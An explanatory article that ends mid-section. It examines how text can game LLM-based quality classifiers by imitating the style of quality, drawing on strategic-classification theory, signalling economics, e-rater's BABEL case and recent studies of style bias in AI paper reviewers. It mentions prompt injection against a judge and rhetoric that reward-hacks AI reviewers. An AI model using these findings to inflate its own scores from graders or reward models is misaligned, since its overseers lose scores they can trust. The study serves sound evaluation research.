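# Gaming LLM-Based Quality Classifiers by Imitating the Style of Quality

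## What is an LLM-based quality classifier, and what counts as gaming it?

A quality classifier is a model that reads a text and returns a score or label for some aspect of its quality, such as depth, sincerity, reasoning or scientific soundness. In an LLM-based classifier, the text is judged by a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or by a smaller model that has learned to reproduce a large one's scores. People use these classifiers when there is more text than anyone could read. They can then use the scores to decide which comments a website shows first, what mark an answer gets, or which web pages are used to train the next language model.

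Gaming an LLM-based quality classifier means getting a high score for text that lacks the quality the classifier is meant to detect. One way is stylistic mimicry, which means imitating the outward marks of that quality, such as the confessional tone of a sincere post or the careful hedging of a good argument. Whether mimicry works depends on what the classifier responds to, which depends on how it was built.

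### How people build them

The simplest method is to give a general-purpose LLM the text and a rubric, meaning the written criteria to apply, and ask for a verdict. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. An early paper on the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), told the model to act as an impartial judge and rate an answer from 1 to 10. Prompts have changed little since. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In another, the model picks the better of two responses. Comparison is common where developers collect preferences, but it doesn't establish whether either response is good enough to pass. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which judges grade students' mathematics solutions against a rubric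 and a reference answer, needs a separate score for each solution.

Rubrics vary widely. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) used an LLM judge to grade referees' reports for understanding, coverage, evidence, constructiveness and conciseness, and told it to ignore the merits of the paper under review. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) had an LLM label posts on X for 78 values, marking each as absent, weakly present or strongly present. Their browser extension then reorders a user's feed according to the values the user picks.

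Developers also use rubric scores to reward a language model during training, so that it learns to produce whatever scores well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual arithmetic. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the judge decides whether the response meets it ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). When all the weights are positive, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

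$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A different method starts from human ratings. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online conversation, collected thousands of comments and had three to ten people tag each one for attributes such as constructiveness, curiosity and personal story. If six out of ten raters called a comment constructive, its label was 0.6. Jigsaw then fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on these labels, continuing the model's training on this narrower task. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) tested the classifiers on 460 American news readers. Readers found the comment section under a political opinion piece more trustworthy when constructive or curious comments came first. The study did not examine whether the comments were accurate.

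Outside researchers could use related classifiers through Perspective API, Jigsaw's public scoring service. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) used it to rank comments by nuance, compassion, personal story, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect. The service shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the method does not depend on it.

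Neither approach is cheap enough for a collection the size of the web. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, solved this by using a large model's scores to train a small classifier. They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then fitted a linear regression on 410,000 of the pages to predict the scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes from each page. They used the other 50,000 pages to check the regression. Finally, they ran the classifier on the whole FineWeb collection of 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

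Test models trained on the pages the filter selected scored 37% on MMLU, an exam across many subjects, compared with 33% for models trained on the unfiltered collection. On ARC, a set of science questions, they scored 57% compared with 46%. Developers still use the filter. For *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, they set a minimum score of 2.75 for some of the web text early in training and raised it to 3.2 later.

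### The quality and its proxy

The target quality is what the operator wants, such as sincerity or sound reasoning. The classifier responds to a proxy, which usually accompanies the target quality but is not the same thing.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a measure can diverge from the concept it is meant to capture. To measure a broad idea like "creativity" well, people should first state explicitly what counts as creative, and only then build an instrument. They often skip the definition and use whatever is easy to measure, or they let crowdworkers label examples by their own judgment and treat a classifier trained on those labels as the definition. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) adds that these concepts are abstract and often contested, so it is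 hard to know whether an instrument is valid.

The gap is easy to miss because developers do report accuracy, and the figures are often good. It matters what they are accurate about:

- Jigsaw's documentation explains a score of 0.8 as an 80% likelihood that a reader would "perceive" the attribute. Its personal-story classifier ranks a comment with the attribute above one without it about 96% of the time. But the raters had only the comment to go on, so a convincing invention counts as a personal story.
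- The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 82% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly discarded pages. Penedo and colleagues took Llama's scores as the truth here, so the figure shows how well a small model copies a large one.
- In Alexandria, the LLM agreed with the rounded average of five annotators 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present. It also landed closer to the average than a typical single annotator did. This is good evidence that the LLM reads posts much as people do, and people can be fooled by a post too.

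Unlike the other filters, the FineWeb-Edu filter is supported by evidence from outside its labels, namely the exam results. They show that the pages it selects are more useful on average, but it could still misjudge particular pages because of their style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, raised their scores. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studied filters that learn from a sample of trusted documents instead of an LLM's labels, and concluded that the "quality" these filters capture is close to similarity of style or subject.

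### Two posts about burnout

To illustrate the distinction, suppose that a support forum wants sincere accounts of burnout and ranks posts with an LLM judge. The judge marks each post from 1 to 5 on each criterion in its rubric: "emotional openness, specific detail, self-reflection". Two members submit posts, which are invented for this example, as are their marks.

The plain post, which within the example is true:

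> I've been off work since March. The doctor called it burnout. I do payroll, and when a colleague left I did hers as well. I made mistakes, then one morning I couldn't start. I'm going back part time in June. Has anyone done that, and did it last?

The confessional post, whose author has never had burnout and made up the scene:

> I've never said this out loud. Last Tuesday at 6:40 I sat in the office car park with my hands shaking on the wheel and cried until the windows fogged. For years I told myself the exhaustion proved I mattered. I think I was frightened of who I'd be if I stopped. I'm still learning to forgive that person.

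| Criterion | Plain post | Confessional post |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional openness | 2 | 5 |
| Specific detail | 3 | 4 |
| Self-reflection | 1 | 5 |
| Total out of 15 | 6 | 14 |

A real judge might mark the pair differently, but these marks are a fair application of the rubric. The plain writer gives the worst moment half a sentence and draws no lesson from it. The confessional writer names a feeling, a time and a place, and then interprets them. If the forum features posts that score 10 or more, it will feature the fabricated account and not the true one. Other scoring formats would also favor the confessional post. A judge comparing the two would pick it, and under equally weighted yes/no criteria it would meet all three, while the plain post might meet only the one for detail.

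The rubric does not mention whether any of it happened, and a stranger could not tell from either post. The forum's proxy for sincerity, its target quality, is a way of writing that sincere people sometimes use.

### Improvement, mimicry and hidden commands

The plain writer could raise that score of 6 honestly by adding two true sentences about what the spring was like and what she would now do differently, which would give the forum a better post. She could also borrow the car park scene, which would raise the score but make the post less truthful. Or she could leave her account as it is and hide a line in it that tells the judge to award full marks.

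Security researchers call that last trick prompt injection. It works because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it is judging in the same stream of text, and the injected text doesn't need to resemble good writing. Once someone finds the command, its purpose is usually clear. Stylistic mimicry contains no command to find, and it can also work on a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's, which computes a score and does not follow instructions. The two problems need different defences, and only mimicry is relevant to whether text can pass for having a quality by imitating its style.

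Telling mimicry from improvement is harder. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the standard account, which is causal. Improvement changes the target variable, here the true quality $Y$, for the better. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction and leaves $Y$ where it was. For a whole population, they measure the improvement that a classifier $f$ encourages as the average quality after people have adapted to it, minus the average before:

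$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{before}}]$$

Miller and colleagues use the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, then extra contributions improve an application without making the applicant a better engineer. The data may look the same in both cases, so they argue that designing good incentives requires knowing what causes what. Similarly, some forum members do come to understand an experience by writing about it, so a rubric that rewards self-reflection could lead one member to reflect and another only to imitate reflection. The classifier cannot see the difference directly. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026),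 people can both game and improve, while the classifier observes only the features they report.

The distinction also affects where an operator should put the pass mark. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) models people who change just enough to reach the pass mark, if they start close enough for the effort to be worthwhile. Here $x$ is a person's features before the change, $x'$ is the features after it, and $y$ is the true label. Older models treat the changes as "cosmetic" and count an error whenever the verdict on $x'$ differs from the original label, $f(x') \neq y(x)$. Shrivastava and colleagues compare the verdict with the label after the change, $f(x') \neq y(x')$, because coursework or training can leave a person better qualified.

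In their model, if all the effort is cosmetic, the remedy is to raise the pass mark by the most anyone could profitably gain, so that the same people pass as before. If some of the effort is real, raising it that far is too harsh. In the simplest case, with a single feature, the best pass mark is between the original and the raised one.

This result assumes that the features predict quality as well after people adapt as they did before. Shrivastava and colleagues defend this assumption for features that represent skills or substantive credentials "rather than mere signals". It matters for prose because a vivid scene in a forum post is very often a mere signal. Perhaps most people who described crying in a car park before the forum began to reward it had really done so. Once the forum rewards such scenes, people may invent them, and the scenes then become a less reliable sign of sincerity.

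People can mimic a style without intending to deceive. A member who has read a hundred confessional posts may pick up their idiom without noticing, and describe an ordinary bad week as a collapse. Another may notice which posts rise and deliberately imitate them, while describing only events that happened. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on users' "folk theories" of how feeds work, and on people who like posts they don't much care for in order to steer the algorithm. Such adjustments fit the definition of gaming in *Strategic Classification* (2015), which covers methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but bring an advantage nobody intended. Whoever wrote the car park post went further and lied. That post is performed vulnerability, which is confessional writing produced for its effect. The term also covers a true disclosure that the writer has exaggerated or calculated.

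If all of these people wrote the same words, a classifier that reads only the text would have no basis for scoring them differently. Their motives still matter for how the forum should respond. Miller and colleagues warn that "gaming" tends to carry a moral judgement, usually made from the operator's point of view, and here that judgement could easily be applied to the wrong person. It makes sense to ban the fabricator, but not someone who had only picked up the way forum members write.

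## Why can the style of a quality stand in for the quality?

The style of a quality can stand in for the quality because the two usually occur together and a classifier has only the text to go by. Developers of essay-scoring software have known this since the 1960s. Ellis Page, who developed the first such system, called the target quality a "trin" and its proxy a "prox". One of his examples was diction. A computer of that time couldn't tell whether a student had chosen apt words, but it could count the words that were not on a list of common ones, and students with better diction tend to use rarer words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Les Perelman (2020), a former director of writing programmes at MIT, compares using such measures to judging homeowners by the books that line their houses. He writes that the owner of such a house is probably well read, but that interior decorators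 also buy books by the foot.

A scoring rule comes to associate style with quality when developers fit it to texts that people have graded. The fitting gives weight to any feature that accompanies high grades, whether or not that feature is the reason for them. An LLM judge acquires its associations less directly, from its training and the rubric in its prompt. A marker of quality is good evidence as long as people who have the quality produce the marker more easily than people who lack it. Once anyone can produce the marker, it is no longer evidence of quality, even if the classifier still detects it accurately.

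### How copying changes what a pass means

Precision is the share of passed texts that really have the target quality. It depends on the base rate $b$ (the share of all texts that have the quality), the pass rate $p$ of those good texts, and the false-pass rate $q$ of the others:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,p}{b\,p + (1-b)\,q}$$

Suppose 1,000 people each send a forum one post, 200 of the posts are good, and the classifier passes every post with a certain marker. The marker appears in 90% of the good posts and 10% of the rest, so the classifier passes 180 good posts and 80 others, and 69% of the posts it passes are good. Now suppose that, of the 720 people whose posts were not good and lacked the marker, half copy it with no effort. The classifier passes 360 more posts, none of them good, and the share of passed posts that are good falls to 29%.

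| | Good posts passed | Other posts passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Half of the other writers without the marker copy it | 180 | 440 | 29% |
| All of the other writers without the marker copy it | 180 | 800 | 18% |

In the last row, the classifier does slightly worse than picking posts at random, because it still rejects the 20 good posts that never had the marker. An operator might not notice any of this. In the second row, the forum's overall pass rate has risen from 26% to 62%, which looks like improvement, and a validation study on the old posts would still give 69%.

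### Signals that cost the unqualified more

Economists have a theory of when a marker keeps its meaning. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considers an employer who can't observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. Applicants can acquire education, which in his example does nothing for their productivity. The more productive applicants' only advantage is that education costs them half as much. Reaching level $y$ costs them $y/2$ and costs the less productive applicants $y$. The employer values a less productive worker at a wage of 1 and a more productive worker at a wage of 2, and pays 2 to anyone who reaches level $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else.

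Reaching $y^*$ raises anyone's wage by 1. Less productive workers would pay $y^*$ for the raise, so they stay out if $y^* > 1$. More productive workers would pay $y^*/2$, so they go ahead if $y^* < 2$. Any requirement with

$$1 < y^* < 2$$

therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be true. But if something cuts the less productive workers' cost to $y/2$ as well, both groups will meet any requirement below 2 and neither will meet one above it. No requirement separates them any more.

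Spence divides observable features into signals, which people can alter, and indices, which they can't. Every word of a text is a signal, while the age of the account that posted it is closer to an index.

A signal's honesty depends on how much more it would cost someone without the quality to send it than someone with it. People often shorten the theory to "signals are honest because they are costly", which is how biologists long explained the peacock's tail. Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that this explanation is wrong. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the importance of the cost difference in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, a laboratory game with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer secretly made some players high-quality or low-quality. These players chose one of two symbols to send to a receiver, who decided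 whether to reward them. They all wanted the reward, but receivers earned money only by rewarding high-quality players and refusing the others.

When both symbols cost the same, players' choices matched their type 49% of the time, which is about chance. The match rose to 56% when one symbol cost everyone 1,500 forints more than the other, and to 71% when it cost low-quality players 1,500 more but high-quality players only 200 more. It made no significant difference whether high-quality players paid for their symbol, got it free or were paid to use it. Even in the best condition, players were far from fully honest, and receivers made the right decision 58% of the time.

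This is encouraging for ordinary forum posts, because sincere members don't have to suffer for their posts to be informative. Someone who really sat in a car park at 6:40 can simply report it, while someone inventing the story has to think of a convincing detail. An LLM can now supply that detail, which removes much of the difference. Painful disclosures may even be harder for sincere members than for inventors, because Spence also counts psychological costs, and admitting a real humiliation may hurt more than making one up.

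### What happened to job applications

The best field evidence for this mechanism comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term jobs with written proposals. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used an LLM to score proposals for coding jobs. Their rubric had nine questions, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Five were about whether the applicant had engaged with the particular job, for example by understanding its goal, and these counted double. The other four covered matters such as relevant experience and clear English. On a sample of proposals, the LLM's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

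Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a proposal scored higher and were more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers behaved as if they knew this. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. The effort that made the signal informative was small, since the average applicant took about a minute and a half to read the job post and reply.

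By 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, but the value employers placed on a higher score had fallen to about $15. Scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of that tool using more than 5 million applications. They measured tailoring by the overlap of keywords between application and job post, so their result doesn't depend on an LLM's judgement. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for applications written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart, so people who still tailored their own applications lost some of the benefit. Employers gave more weight to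 applicants' past records on the site, which may be sensible but makes it harder for newcomers to get started.

It is less certain how much harm this does. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market and simulated it without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues examined actual outcomes over the first five months and found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though they regard this finding as preliminary.

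I would not put the loss of meaning down to a mistake by the LLM judge.

 The judge measured tailoring about as well as people do. Tailoring had simply stopped being good evidence of ability.

### Designing for people who adapt

An operator who expects people to adapt can try to plan for it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters model this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees it and may then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1. A rejected Contestant with features $x$ will therefore switch to accepted features $x'$ whenever the cost is less than the difference:

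$$c(x, x') < 2$$

The Jury wants to reach the verdict that would be right for the original features. For example, a school might admit children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success but which parents can raise by buying more. The remedy is again a higher pass mark, set at more books than an unqualified family would find worth buying. On real data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, this approach beat a standard classifier even when the estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right.

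The plan depends on changes to a text taking effort. If they take none, anyone can produce a text that the classifier accepts, so it ends up accepting everyone or no one. On the forum where 20% of posts are good, the most accurate policy would be to reject everything, which is right 80% of the time but useless. Keeping the classifier secret isn't a dependable alternative, because people can learn a lot about how it works from its decisions, especially if they can submit many drafts.

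This model treats every change as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can encourage real effort instead. In their classroom example, a student can study, which helps with both a test and homework, or cheat on either one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of study adds 6 points to each, while an hour of cheating adds 10 points to only one. A teacher who counts only the test encourages cheating, which earns 10 points an hour against 6 for study, but counting both equally encourages study, which then earns 12.

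If cheating earned 15 points an hour, no weighting would help, because the student could match an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating on each piece of work and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can induce the wanted effort only if people can't exchange it for unwanted effort that produces better features. A rubric with several criteria can therefore discourage mimicry when each criterion takes separate work to fake. That protection is weak against an LLM, which can add openness, detail and self-reflection to a post in a single draft.

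Repeated assessment helps, up to a point. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) compares the unit cost of improvement, $c^+$, with the unit cost of gaming, $c^-$. In a single round nobody improves if $c^+ > c^-$. Over many rounds an improvement keeps paying off, so nobody improves only if

$$(1 - \beta\gamma)\,c^+ > c^-$$

where $\beta\gamma$, which is below 1, combines how much people care about later rounds and how much of an improvement they retain. If $\beta\gamma$ is 0.8, improvement can cost up to five times as much as gaming and still be worthwhile. If gaming is free, no design of the classifier can make people improve. The temptation also varies between people: in the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), those close to the pass mark prefer cheap manipulation that might fail to costly improvement that would succeed.

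### Nonsense essays with top marks

E-rater, the essay-scoring software of Educational Testing Service (ETS), is the best-known case of a proxy diverging from its target. ETS has used it alongside human graders on the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. E-rater predicts the score a human would give, using a linear regression on features such as grammatical errors, organisation, and the length and rarity of the words.

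In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates set out to show that an essay could have the right features and no meaning. In four weekly meetings, they wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that generates grammatical gibberish from up to three keywords. A typical sentence reads: "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic." They submitted its essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. Of 38 scored essays, 16 received the top mark of 6, 18 received a 5, and none received less than a 4. All but two of the essays that scored 6 were between 950 and 999 words long. According to Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator*, the automatic feedback credited such essays with "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

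Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at ETS, reproduced the problem on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays, most of which scored 4 or 5. They attribute the high scores to e-rater adding up the values of its features without checking whether those values are normal. BABEL's words were so rare that its scores on the vocabulary feature didn't overlap at all with those of real students. The regression added points for this rarity, which a human would have found suspicious.

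The same oddity made the essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a second classifier on e-rater's features, and it separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error in 41,260 test cases. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human graders had given all but one of those the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score. A BABEL essay would probably not have succeeded in a real exam anyway, because another human grades the essay when e-rater and the first human grader disagree widely.

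Perelman objects that the detector solves a problem nobody had, since no student could run BABEL in an exam hall. But students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and a detector trained on BABEL's output would almost certainly miss essays written that way. He also points out that the newer version of e-rater in the ETS study still gave many of the nonsense essays a 5.

Perelman is right that detecting one generator's essays does not remove the proxy, and Cahill and colleagues themselves describe BABEL as an extreme case that is easier to spot than partial nonsense. How much real students could gain is less clear. In an earlier ETS experiment, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80–90% of scores unchanged. Perelman answers that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. He also cites ETS research in which e-rater scored essays from mainland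 China more than half a point higher than human graders did. The researchers suggested memorised passages as one possible reason but had not shown that they were the cause.

### How LLM judges differ

Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) note that older systems could not measure whether an essay's content was meaningful or its argument good. In one study they cite, content accounted for only 1–6% of the variation in scores from a product based on e-rater. An LLM judge processes words in context instead of counting features, and can answer questions such as whether a job applicant understood the task. It should easily recognize that BABEL's sentences make no sense. The FineWeb-Edu filter falls between the two. Like e-rater, it uses a linear regression, but on an embedding that carries some information about meaning.

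Text that imitates quality to fool an LLM judge therefore has to be coherent and on topic. Writing such text used to require some understanding, but now another LLM can write it. A judge can still misread a text, for example by mistaking a confident tone for a sound argument, and a better model may fix that. But it doesn't help when the judge has read the text correctly and the text is no longer evidence of what the operator wants to know, as happened with the job applications.

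LLM judges are also harder to inspect. Perelman's team could design BABEL around ETS's published descriptions of e-rater's features. An LLM judge has no such list of features, so its operator has to experiment to find out what affects the score.

### When style is part of the quality

Good style is often part of what makes a text good. A writing test is meant to measure clear sentences, sound grammar and sensible organisation, among other things, so a student who learns to produce them has improved. But even in a writing test, a stylistic feature improves a text only when the writer uses it well. Perelman criticised e-rater partly because it favoured long, rare words, which most guides to good English advise against.

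A useful check is whether two people could submit the same words when only one of them has the quality. That can't happen if the operator wants readable text, because the text is equally readable whoever or whatever wrote it. It can happen if the operator wants to know whether a student can write, because one of the two might have used an LLM, and a well-written essay is evidence of skill only if the student wrote it. Employers on Freelancer.com were in a similar position, since a good proposal was useful to them only as a sign of who would do the job well.

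Clarity is a real merit in reasoning because setting out the steps of an argument makes it easier to check. But an argument with careful hedges and orderly paragraphs can still rest on a false premise.

The objection fails for sincerity and truth because they depend on facts outside the text. If the scene in the car park had happened, the confessional post about burnout could have used exactly the same words and been sincere.

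## How much does style raise a score when the content stays the same?

Style usually raises a score only slightly if the judge is a recent model and the writer makes one planned change without seeing the score. In two large experiments from 2026, restyling a scientific paper changed its average rating by less than a point on a ten-point scale, and often by only one or two tenths of a point. Effects are larger with some older and smaller judges, and when someone keeps adjusting a text in response to its scores. Even a small change in score can change the verdict on a text near the pass mark.

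To isolate the effect of style, researchers compare versions of the same text, because papers with better content are often better written too. The weakness of this method is that an LLM usually does the rewriting and may add or lose some content.

### Research ideas in 15 versions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built a benchmark called SciStyleBench from the ideas in 600 papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences. Each idea comes in 15 versions written by the LLM DeepSeek-V3. Six change only the presentation: one is wordier, one has a grand narrative, one sounds more certain, one stresses novelty, one stresses practical value, and one combines the grand narrative, novelty and practical value. Another six change the substance, for example by adding a logical flaw or removing the support for a claim, and some of these are also packaged persuasively.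 The other three are the original, a paraphrase and a plain version.

Six judges scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Four were general-purpose models (two sizes of Qwen3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2) and two specialised in scientific reviewing. The judges worked under three conditions: without background literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers retrieved for the particular idea.

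The main measure, the Style Bias Index, is the average gap between a judge's score $J$ for a restyled version and its score for the paraphrase:

$$\text{SBI} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,J(\text{restyled}) - J(\text{paraphrase})\,\bigr|$$

Ji and colleagues' index averaged 0.566 for the four general-purpose judges, or a little over half a point per criterion. They don't give the range of the scoring scale, so the figure is hard to compare with others. The index ignores the sign of the gap, so a half-point loss counts the same as a half-point gain, and random variation in a judge's scores also raises the index. It therefore shows that scores are unstable under restyling, but doesn't show that style inflates them.

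Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.185, but a judge should change its clarity score when the wording changes. Feasibility scores moved the second most, by 0.702, which is harder to justify because grander wording doesn't make an idea easier to carry out. Some of the movement may come from changes in content. Human annotators found that about 93% of the pairs they checked kept the same substance, but this fell to 87.5% for the version that combined three kinds of hype.

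Two other tests measured whether the judges could recognise substance. In the first, a judge had to score the better of two versions above the other, such as the plain idea above the flawed one. The general-purpose judges did so 50% of the time. The second compared a sound idea in plain language with a weak version in persuasive language, and the sound idea scored higher 55% of the time. Both results are poor, though not quite the same as guessing, because ties count as failures.

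Much of the poor average comes from one judge, however. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, chose the sound idea in only 1% of the persuasive pairs when it had no background literature, while Qwen3.5-4B chose it in 94%. The other three judges without Llama average 0.43 on the style index, 62% on the first test and 70% on the second. So the benchmark is good evidence that some judges are easily swayed by presentation, but weak evidence about LLM judges in general.

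A low style index isn't reassuring by itself either. OpenReviewer, one of the two specialist models, scored only 0.078 when given papers from the same field, but it also failed to identify the better version in any pair, probably because it gave nearly everything the same score.

The ranking matters more than the points to an operator who only has room for the best ideas. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the top of the plain list. Different ideas took 4.6% of the places in the top five and 15.9% of those in the top thirty.

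They also tried to fix the problem by prompting the judges to consider the influence of style, but this made almost no difference (the index went from 0.566 to 0.581). They then trained a small model, SciStyleExtractor, to identify each text's kind of style, how far it departed from neutral prose, and what the judges should not reward. Given this information, the judges recognised the better version 76% of the time and chose the sound idea over the persuasive one 90% of the time.

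The extractor made judges much better at detecting weak ideas, but style still affected their scores. The average style index fell only to 0.501. The index fell for the two smaller general-purpose judges but rose for the two larger ones, from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Which kinds of style matter

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested stronger judges on peer review. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026 and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in several ways. In one pair of rewrites, one version hedged its claims and the other stated them firmly. In another pair, one version had features that linguists associate with native academic English and the other had features they associate with non-native academic English, but neither had grammatical mistakes. Six LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet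 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

Native and non-native versions received almost identical ratings. To test whether the judges could detect the difference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style. Those three then rated the native version higher two to seven times as often as the non-native one, which suggests that they could detect the difference but had mostly not used it in their earlier ratings.

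All six judges rated the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, with ratios from 1.3 to 7. The largest ratio makes the effect look bigger than it was, because the judge that produced it, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave both versions the same rating 54% of the time. Its average ratings were 4.6 for the confident version and 4.2 for the hedged one. GPT-5.5's averages were 3.6 and 3.5, a gap much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.48 in its ratings when it reviews the same paper repeatedly. An individual author would struggle to notice the effect, although it would show up across thousands of papers.

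How many verdicts style changes also depends on how close a judge's ratings are to the pass mark. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Its average rating was close to the pass mark, so a shift of 0.4 changed many verdicts. Two of the other judges rated nearly everything well above 4.5, and almost none of their verdicts changed.

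Most of this effect is a penalty for hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. All six judges rated the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. In a further experiment, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings of all three judges tested, while removing emphatic words significantly changed the ratings of only one. Somebody who writes ordinary academic prose would therefore gain little by sounding surer, and less than a careful author loses by qualifying every claim.

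Hedging may change a paper's content as well as its style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage from their own introduction. The confident version describes a framework that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The hedged version has "while seeking to preserve" it, which no longer implies success, so a reviewer would have some reason to trust the framework less. In automated checks, the rewrites preserved content well overall, but the hedged versions scored lowest for factual consistency.

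*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) divides rhetoric more finely, into six dimensions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR papers of widely varying quality, pushing each dimension in both directions. For example, one version emphasised a paper's favourable comparisons and its opposite played them down. Five LLMs reviewed the rewritten papers.

On average, strengthening one dimension raised the overall rating by 0.16 points and weakening it lowered the rating by 0.14. Most of the effect came from three dimensions:

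- Emphasising the evidence added 0.29 points, and playing it down cost 0.30.
- Claiming novelty more assertively added 0.19, and claiming it more cautiously cost 0.35.
- Describing the work's scope more broadly added 0.14, and describing it more narrowly cost 0.29.

More sophisticated vocabulary and sentence structure added 0.02 points, and simpler language added 0.01. Together with the result for native and non-native English, this suggests that current judges don't favor rare words the way e-rater does. A paper's claims about its own merits affect their scores more, as if the judges partly accepted those claims as true.

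As in the previous experiment, modest changes in score could change verdicts. The share of ratings of 6 or higher, which means an acceptable paper on this scale, was 13 percentage points greater when the rewrite emphasised the evidence than when it played it down. But Claude Sonnet 5 gave papers lower ratings on average after GPT-5.5 had rewritten them, even when the rewrite was meant to promote them.

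The effect of a rewrite also depended on the paper's original rating. Emphasising the evidence raised the rating by about a point when a judge had first given the paper between 1 and 3, but lowered it by 0.19 when the judge had first given it 8 or more. Papers with very low ratings often gained even from rewrites meant to weaken them. Part of this is probably chance, because a judge's ratings vary from one run to the next and an unusually low one will tend to rise even if the paper stays the same. If a rejected paper scores better after restyling, the new style may therefore not be the reason.

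Li and colleagues also told the judges, in a stricter prompt, not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the judges less sensitive to rhetoric.

### What judges weigh when they choose

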